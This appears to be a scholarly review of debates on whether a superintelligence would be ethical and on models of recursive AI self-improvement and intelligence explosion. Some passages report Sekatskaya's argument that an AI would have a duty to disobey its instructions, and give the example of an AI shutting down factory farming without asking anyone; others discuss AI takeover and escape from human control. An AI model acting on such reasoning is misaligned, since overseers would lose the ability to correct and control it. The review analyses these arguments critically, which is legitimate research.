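Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, a chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, tried to show that unclear goals could lead a superintelligence to ethics. The argument uses several of Bostrom's own assumptions:

1. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is unclear. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because no paper or people remain. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.
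2. It cannot learn this by consulting a deeper goal, since the deeper goal would then be its real final goal. It has to make its beliefs and aims fit together. People do something similar when they want to be happy and have to work out what a happy life would contain.
3. The aims must also fit together over time. Software can copy itself and split, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant. The AI will want all of them to pursue the same goal.
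4. The connection also runs backwards. Its designers had something in mind when they built it, so it will look to their intentions to find out what its goal is. It will realise that they wanted paperclips to hold paper.
5. The designers' goals were in turn connected with other people's. The AI will find no sharp boundary around them, and will try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

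The first step is a good one. A machine that wants *useful* paperclips needs people with papers to clip, which makes it far less frightening. The fourth step is the weakest. An AI has a reason to give its descendants its own goal, since they will then make more paperclips, but it has no such reason to adopt its designers' goals, which might mean making fewer. A man may know that his parents had him so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist. The AI could also make its aims just as consistent by counting staples as paperclips and ignoring usefulness. Designers might train it to follow their intentions whenever its instructions were unclear, but its good behaviour would then come from the training rather than from its intelligence.

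Petersen accepted one important exception, which is that programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size, and leave the AI nothing to learn about its goal. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. Giving each of the five steps an independent 80 per cent chance produces roughly the same figure, but 80 per cent seems high for step 4.

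### What would make intelligence enough

Suppose that reflection led an AI to ask what is right, not just what it wants. Häggström sets out what else would have to be true for the answer to change its behaviour:

- There are objective moral facts, as moral realism holds.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them acts on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips, and most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails.

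Philosophers usually defend the third condition by appealing to moral internalism, but the ordinary version is too weak for the Tall Order, which requires moral motives that outweigh all others. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines that version as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong necessarily has at least a minimal motive not to do it. Other motives can outweigh a minimal one. An AI whose motive against killing someone was only as strong as its desire for one paperclip would kill that person to get two.

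Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent favoured its opposite, externalism. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would be both realists and internalists. Dung expects realists to favour externalism more than other philosophers do, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

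Dung's main objection applies even to the strongest internalism. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that when the professor calls theft wrong, he is not making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because he is only repeating what others call wrong. They would likewise have to say that a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore does not rule out that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

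An internalist could answer, as some would answer Bostrom, that such a machine does not fully understand ethics and so is not a superintelligence. But the machine could still be good enough at strategy, engineering and persuasion to take over.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, made a more promising, causal claim in 2020. He suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, citing evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability, which would make an immoral superintelligence less likely, though not impossible. However, psychopaths have human brains, and deficits that occur together in humans need not do so in a machine.

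The truth might also lie between orthogonality and the Tall Order. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if orthogonality is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. If there were instead a few dozen such places, designers would have to find out which are good for people and start the AI close enough to one of those. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

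### Kant's route and a restatement in 2026

Followers of Kant try to justify morality without appealing to a separate realm of moral facts. They argue that anyone who reasons and acts is already committed to morality, so an immoral agent is making a mistake by its own standards. Christine Korsgaard is perhaps the best-known modern defender of this view. As Petersen describes it, simply seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world makes an agent ethical. Petersen also reports Allan Gibbard's objection that we seem able to imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

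The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he had found one. *Safety without alignment* (2023) applies his argument to AI and holds that its conclusion binds any human or machine that acts with purpose and reasons rationally. In outline:

1. I act in order to achieve purposes.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
3. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. I claim it because I am an agent, so I must grant the same right to every other agent.

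*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a project to formalise and assess this argument by computer. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from stated premises, but not that a machine must accept those premises. The doubtful step is the one from needing something to having a right to it. A paperclip maximiser could do everything possible to keep its electricity on without believing that anyone was obliged to supply it. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency does not require it to grant one to others.

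In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) revived the hope that a rational AI would arrive at morality on its own. Sekatskaya compares moral truths to mathematical ones. Humans, machines and extraterrestrials would all accept the same correct proof, so if there are objective moral truths, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree on them too. But Sekatskaya also holds that free agents deserve praise or blame because they can break moral rules, unlike physical laws. This makes the conclusion less reassuring, because an AI free enough to deserve praise for sparing humans could also choose to harm them.

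Sekatskaya then asks why an AI that could rewrite itself would not delete whatever moral sense it had. The answer resembles the story of Gandhi's pill. Anyone with a normal moral sense would refuse a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make them stop caring about babies, even for a reward. Similarly, an AI that wholeheartedly identified with humane values might choose to keep them. This is a reasonable argument about an AI that already has such values, but it is a general argument for goal preservation. It applies equally to a sadist offered a pill that would make him kind, so it does not explain how an AI would come to have humane values. Sekatskaya suggests that an AI might absorb them from human writing, acquire them in training, or adopt them because cooperation benefits it. The last of these depends on people having something to offer. Sekatskaya also argues that AI agents will not keep humane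 values if people control them by force and deny them rights.

### Morality that doesn't favour people

Whether a moral superintelligence would look after us depends on what morality requires, though many who hope for one assume that it would. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered the possibility that only the balance of pleasure over pain ultimately matters. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so it would convert us too. Bostrom suggested that if people could still choose the AI's values, they might compromise by keeping the Milky Way for themselves and letting the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

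Müller and Cannon raise the possibility that morality favours human extinction and see some arguments for that view, but they do not advocate it. Dung accepts that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Sekatskaya argues that an AI would have a duty to disobey its instructions if it discovered that they conflicted with objective morality. It is easier to imagine a less drastic conflict, in which the AI decides, for example, that factory farming is indefensible and shuts it down without asking anyone. Even a proof that every superintelligence is moral would therefore reassure only people who were confident that acting morally would not mean acting against them.

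### What people expect of clever machines

Some everyday evidence supports the feeling that intelligence and goodness go together. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. However, many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had urgent personal reasons to oppose Hitler, which complicates the comparison. Armstrong gives counterexamples, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics and an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's lethal experiments on prisoners.

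Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether ordinary people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine preregistered studies with a reported total of 3,895 participants, most of them British (the samples they list add up to 3,913). In four pilot studies, people expected more intelligent AI to be more moral. One pilot used a breakthrough in vaccine research to illustrate the AI's intelligence, which might have made the AI sound benevolent, so the later studies used neutral descriptions.

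The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. Some participants read that experts had rated one of them as very high or very low in intelligence. Others read that one of them had low intelligence and suddenly became far more intelligent, OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning and Tom through a pill.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect of higher intelligence |
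|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Different people read about high and low intelligence | Both agents seemed more moral |
| 1b | 739 | The same people gave ratings before and after the breakthrough | Both seemed more moral, the AI especially |
| 2a | 353 | As 1a, with intelligence defined as skill at reaching goals | Both seemed to know more about morality and to care more about it |
| 2b | 362 | As 1b, with the same definition | As 2a, with a bigger rise in caring for the AI |
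| 3 | 365 | People estimated how much the breakthrough would change each trait | They expected both knowing and caring to increase |

The last three studies separate understanding morality from being motivated by it. Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. It is reasonable to expect an AI with more of this ability to predict more accurately what people will call wrong, but participants also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In study 2b, the breakthrough raised ratings of moral motivation on a seven-point scale by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI.

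In the same study, trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed. The results on danger were inconsistent. Greater intelligence made the AI seem slightly less dangerous in study 2b and more dangerous in study 3, and had no clear effect in studies 1a or 2a. People may think that a more intelligent machine has better intentions but could also do more harm.

These findings are about what people believe, and Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. But the findings are a reason to be wary of one's own sense that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is absurd, since people seem to attribute good motives to a machine when told only that it is good at achieving its goals.

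Inferring a model's morality from its intelligence may often give the right answer today, because more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the effort developers put into safety training. They worry that people who credit the good behaviour to intelligence will see less need to pay for the training that produces it.

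## 2024: the charge that the growth assumptions lack support

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenged the argument's assumptions about growth and left aside its claims about goals. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect runaway growth after that.

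### How long the growth has to last

Thorstad takes his definition of the singularity from an anthology that Amnon Eden and colleagues edited in 2012. On this definition, people who believe in a singularity pick a quantity and predict that it will grow at an accelerating rate, leading to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI, and the discontinuity comes when AI is so far ahead of humans that humanity's fate depends on it.

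"Accelerating" can mean that a quantity adds more at each step or that its percentage growth rate rises. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 accelerates only in the first sense, because its percentage growth is steady. Such growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain takes nearly 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. Most people who predict an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate also rises and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, as it does in Solomonoff's and Bostrom's equations.

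Hyperbolic growth has often failed to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a formula, fitted to past figures, that predicted an infinite population in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that an argument for an intelligence explosion must show that AI improvement will keep accelerating while intelligence grows by several factors of ten, not just that it is accelerating now.

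A reader disputed this in the comments on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on an effective altruism forum. The reader thought a few days of explosive growth might be enough, because the break in history comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate. Thorstad replied that growth which soon stopped would resemble world population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to falling into a black hole. The reader is right about the danger, which depends on whether AI escapes human control, and nobody knows whether that would take a thousandfold gain. But the writers Thorstad criticises predicted much larger gains than a brief burst of growth might bring. Chalmers wrote of machines as far above us as we are above mice, and Loosemore, with Ben Goertzel, set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

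### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth assumptions. The first is that the burden of proof lies with their defenders. Because sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual, he thinks the prediction should start with a low probability, which its defenders need a great deal of evidence to raise. The other four reasons are obstacles he expects to slow the growth.

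One obstacle Thorstad raises is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish near the surface go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad's main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more people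 and money. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

But the number of AI systems doing research might also grow. In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, growth will steadily slow even when AI does all the research. Another commenter on *Summary* pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the amount of research that AI systems do could grow faster than the difficulty. In the journal article, Thorstad avoids this mistake by claiming only that a fixed amount of research will achieve less and less.

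His own semiconductor figures can be used to estimate how much this matters. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Solomonoff assumed that the researchers run on the computers they improve. On that assumption, if the first doubling takes two years, the second requires 14 per cent more work but has twice as many researchers, so it takes just under 14 months. The third takes just under eight. The infinite series adds up to about 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if ideas never became harder to find.

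The doublings would slow down only if each one required more than twice as much research as the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses the same threshold as a ratio called the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for growth to be hyperbolic. This does not show that an explosion will happen, since new chips also need factories, and good ideas for software may run out faster than those for hardware did. But the eighteen-fold fall is not, by itself, evidence against an explosion. The drug figures are even less relevant, because an approved drug does not help to discover the next one.

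The calculation assumes that a copied AI adds as much as a newly hired researcher. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, debated this with a reader of *rebooting the singularity*, a post announcing a paper he wrote with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. The reader argued that identical copies share blind spots, and that a company staffed by them would be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. He argued that her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept people who are less and less capable than she is.

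Neither of them had data on this. In the semiconductor example, though, the result would hold even if copies were much less useful than new recruits. If doubling the number of copies raised research output by only 50 per cent, the whole series of doublings would still take about 8.4 years. The doublings would stop getting shorter only if the gain were 14 per cent or less.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

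Extra researchers don't help with a step that nobody can speed up. If a computation takes ten hours and programmers can shorten only nine of them, it will always take at least an hour, so it can never become more than ten times faster. Thorstad, who takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, expects many such steps in the improvement of AI. Companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and he finds it implausible that they could do all of this thousands of times faster overnight.

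He writes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in another that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example supports only the first claim. If a bottleneck limited AI research to ten times its present speed, researchers would still make a decade's progress in a year.

The length of each test is a bottleneck that Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to quantify. In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *q* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is

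β + (1 − β)q

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and an agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but can never exceed ninefold (0.9 / 0.1). In simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 9.4 units of time to finish when an ordinary test took one unit, and 902 when it took 100.

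The ninefold ceiling follows from treating intelligence purely as skill at choosing what to test. An AI that invented quicker tests, learned more from each one or ran hundreds at once could exceed it. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but it includes training runs that last for months.

Thorstad also expects AI to run into physical limits, as chip makers have. Their best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits with more of them are harder to cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. AI will certainly meet some limits, but an intelligence explosion could take it far beyond humans first. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human intelligence on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power. Limits on transistors also don't determine how much the software on existing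 chips could improve. Thorstad suggests that today's algorithms may already be close to the best possible, but he gives no evidence for this.

### What more computing power buys

Thorstad's remaining reason is that huge gains in hardware have produced small gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what such a claim could mean. If intelligence instead rises much more slowly than computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to improve faster than exponentially.

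However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In chess and Go, every 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR has since supplied one, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. There is no special reason to treat any of these scales as the measure of intelligence, and none directly measures how good a system is at improving AI.

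The argument also applies only to making a single system more intelligent. People can instead use extra hardware to run more copies of a system, and twice as many computers will run twice as many copies, however intelligent each one is. Kirk-Giannini made a similar point when the reader of *rebooting the singularity* objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good. The copies would be working on different tasks, not trying to improve one answer. Unless they discovered how to build more intelligent systems, the result would be an enormous workforce of ordinary ability rather than a superintelligence.

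### Turing's example and Bostrom's history

Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which links gains in intelligence to equal gains in design ability. Chalmers had supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

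Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability here, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then Turing's machines would have to be good designers themselves, and it isn't clear that they could design anything. These objections are convincing and leave the thesis without support, although it could still be true for long enough to take AI well past human level.

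Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement. Thorstad agrees that three of them describe real ways to improve AI, namely simplifying a brain emulation, giving a system more to read, and adding hardware, but he sees no reason to think they would work for long. He says the other two only restate the hope of an explosion. They are that a single insight might be all that is missing, and that AI might suddenly advance once its general reasoning became good enough to direct its own improvement.

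Thorstad has two objections to Bostrom's 18-month example. The effort behind Moore's law was not constant, though the example assumes it was, and intelligence did not double whenever hardware did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The objection about effort does little to weaken Bostrom's example by itself. Bostrom measures recalcitrance by the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence, not for each doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew eighteen-fold, while the number of transistors doubled 21 times, an increase of more than two million-fold. If intelligence had grown in proportion to hardware, recalcitrance would still have fallen steeply, roughly as 1/*I*^0.8 instead of Bostrom's 1/*I*. Once AI was doing most of the work, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to about *I*^1.8 instead of *I*^2, and would still become infinite in finite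 time. Thorstad's case against the example therefore depends almost entirely on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware, and the evidence for that claim depends on the choice of scale.

### The case for a smaller explosion

In a 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he called them "undersupported". This is easier to defend, because he only has to show that the arguments for an explosion are weak, not that there won't be one. But he still writes in the published version that it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, and his five reasons don't establish that.

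The commenter who had raised the growing supply of AI research also questioned whether the burden of proof should be so heavy. According to work by David Roodman, the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so continued hyperbolic growth might not be extraordinary. World population is a reason for caution here too, since it once fitted a hyperbola but no longer does.

The evidence a believer needs also depends on how much growth they predict. Kirk-Giannini defended a modest prediction in *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk at AIH Lab's workshop *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs* (2024) in Hong Kong that December. According to the talk's abstract, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI models can do, quickly and in ways that matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced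 the fuller paper with Davidson the following July. The paper distinguishes a weak from a strong version of the hypothesis and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying and much easier to support.

Thorstad told Haimes in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what they had claimed. He had no objection to the smaller claim but called it "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". He is right that Chalmers and Bostrom predicted more than this, but a smaller claim may be enough to justify the worry. If AI made AI research ten times faster for one year, before the easy ideas ran out and progress returned to its old pace, lawmakers who thought they had ten years to prepare would have had one. This could happen without anything becoming infinite or any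 machine being as far above people as people are above mice.

Thorstad also explains which claims are harder to defend without hyperbolic growth. If AI improves slowly, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to react. If the danger is decades away, safety work on today's systems may be of little use by then. And if AI is less powerful, anyone predicting catastrophe must show how it could destroy or permanently disempower humanity by ordinary means, such as hacking, money and persuasion. A short burst of progress within the next few years would make the danger more urgent and leave little time to react, but it would not show that ten years' progress is enough to overpower everyone.

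## 2025 and 2026: mathematical models of the feedback loop

Thorstad's main complaint was that nobody had given good reasons to expect runaway growth. From 2025, several economists and forecasters tried to provide some. They wrote the feedback loop as an equation and looked for data on each term. Most left out new chips, because factories take years to build, and asked whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion just by improving the software on existing computers.

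### Better software on the same computers

The equation comes from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord sets out the version for AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that AI can do with each unit of computing power, and let *L* be the total amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by about 16 per cent if the amount of labour stays the same.

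While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *L* equals the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = k A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β and k = δC^λ

With a fixed stock of computers, *k* is constant. The growth exponent *p* is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Most writers express this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. Each doubling of efficiency adds labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides it by 2^β. If *r* is above 1, the added labour has the larger effect and growth accelerates. Ord uses *r* for the exponent *p*, so an *r* of 1.1 in that paper differs in meaning from an *r* of 1.1 in the others.

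Growth can be slow even above the threshold. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, so that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in about eight months. The table shows how long various gains take.

| Growth exponent p | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 years | 10 years | 30 years | never |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | never |
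| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | just under 2 years | 2 years |

With an exponent of 1.1, efficiency takes five years to rise a thousandfold, only about two years less than under ordinary exponential growth. A forecast of fast takeoff therefore requires a higher exponent or faster initial growth. If *k* were 10 instead of 1, all the times in the table would be a tenth as long.

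### Eth and Davidson's estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same computers can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, each doubling is a quarter shorter than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 8 months. The value of *r* is about 0.6 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

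*r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, whoever does the research, so researchers can estimate it before research is automated. The research group Epoch AI estimated *r* for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It also estimated *r* at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The semiconductor figures that Thorstad used imply an *r* of about 5 for chips.

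Eth and Davidson thought the image-recognition figure was incomplete because it covers only the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. It leaves out what developers gain by adjusting the system after training, or by using the computing power they save to train a more capable one. Including these gains raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would lack. They put the chance of an explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

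A fizzle could still be alarming at first. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five doublings produce a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together, except that it would start from systems that can already do AI research. With an *r* of 3, the four doublings after the first would instead take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

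More data might not have narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives separate estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and these also fall on both sides of 1. The essay attributes this to poor measures of both research effort and its results. Existing data can't distinguish an *r* of 0.9 from an *r* of 1.1, even though the two values imply opposite long-run outcomes.

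### From r to a forecast

Even a reliable value of *r* would not be enough to predict how fast the explosion would start or when it would end. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) added estimates of both and ran many simulations with values drawn from the resulting ranges.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations start when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect it to make software progress only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. One reason is that the researchers still share the same computers for their experiments. In one calculation, Davidson and Houlden give labour and computing power equal weight, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having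 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by only a further 2.8, because some effort is duplicated. The combined speed-up is about 15. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to a figure between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower one, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

They reached their central estimate of *r* by adjusting Epoch's 1.4 five times:

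| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers keep improving models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware brings a fresh supply of easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

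Each step is reasonable, but several rest on judgement, and the result is close to the threshold. Without the first adjustment, which doubles *r*, the final figure would be 0.6 and the central forecast would be a fizzle. Davidson and Houlden based that doubling on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Their error range is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6.

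The remaining estimate is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden assumed to be between 6 and 16 factors of ten. They compared the computing power that training such an AI might take with the much smaller amount a human brain uses in 30 years of learning. They then guessed how far AI could surpass the brain, since the brain has to learn from limited experience and fit inside a skull. In the simulations, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

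Their results were:

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They thought that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take a major change in how AI works. They therefore forecast a slower explosion than Bostrom, who found days or weeks plausible. Their forecast assumes that no company buys more computers during the explosion and that nobody pauses to check whether the work is safe.

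This forecast is fast mostly because software progress starts fast. Davidson and Houlden's central estimates are 0.3 for λ, after allowing for the need for computing power (they call this adjusted value *p*), and 0.25 for β, which gives a growth exponent of just 1.05. At the starting speed in the earlier table, growth with such a small exponent would take 20 years to reach infinity. But they estimate that software, measured by how much research it can do, already doubles every three months, and an eightfold speed-up shortens this to 11 days. If *r* never fell, growth with the same exponent would then reach infinity in about 11 months. Doubting the eightfold speed-up is therefore as good a reason to reject the forecast as doubting that *r* is above 1.

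Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson agreed that the limits were much more uncertain than the simulations allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The explosion could also be smaller if the limits are close.

### Can researchers replace computers?

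Davidson and Houlden give labour and computing power fixed weights, and so assume that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, although less and less efficiently. Many critics deny this, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas on computers.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, the company can do so fairly easily, and if it is below 1, the company needs both. Suppose that researchers and computing power initially matter equally, and that a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers. Its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and slightly less than twofold if it is 0.5. At 0.5, no number of additional researchers could fully double the effort.

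In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this affects the feedback loop. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that *r* must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, labour counts for less and the condition is harder to meet. If it is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, and an explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. A low elasticity would also rule out most of Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and compute equally important at the start, 900 times as much labour would not quite double the pace of research.

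To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computing from chip rental rates.

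Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which would easily allow an intelligence explosion. Their second was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

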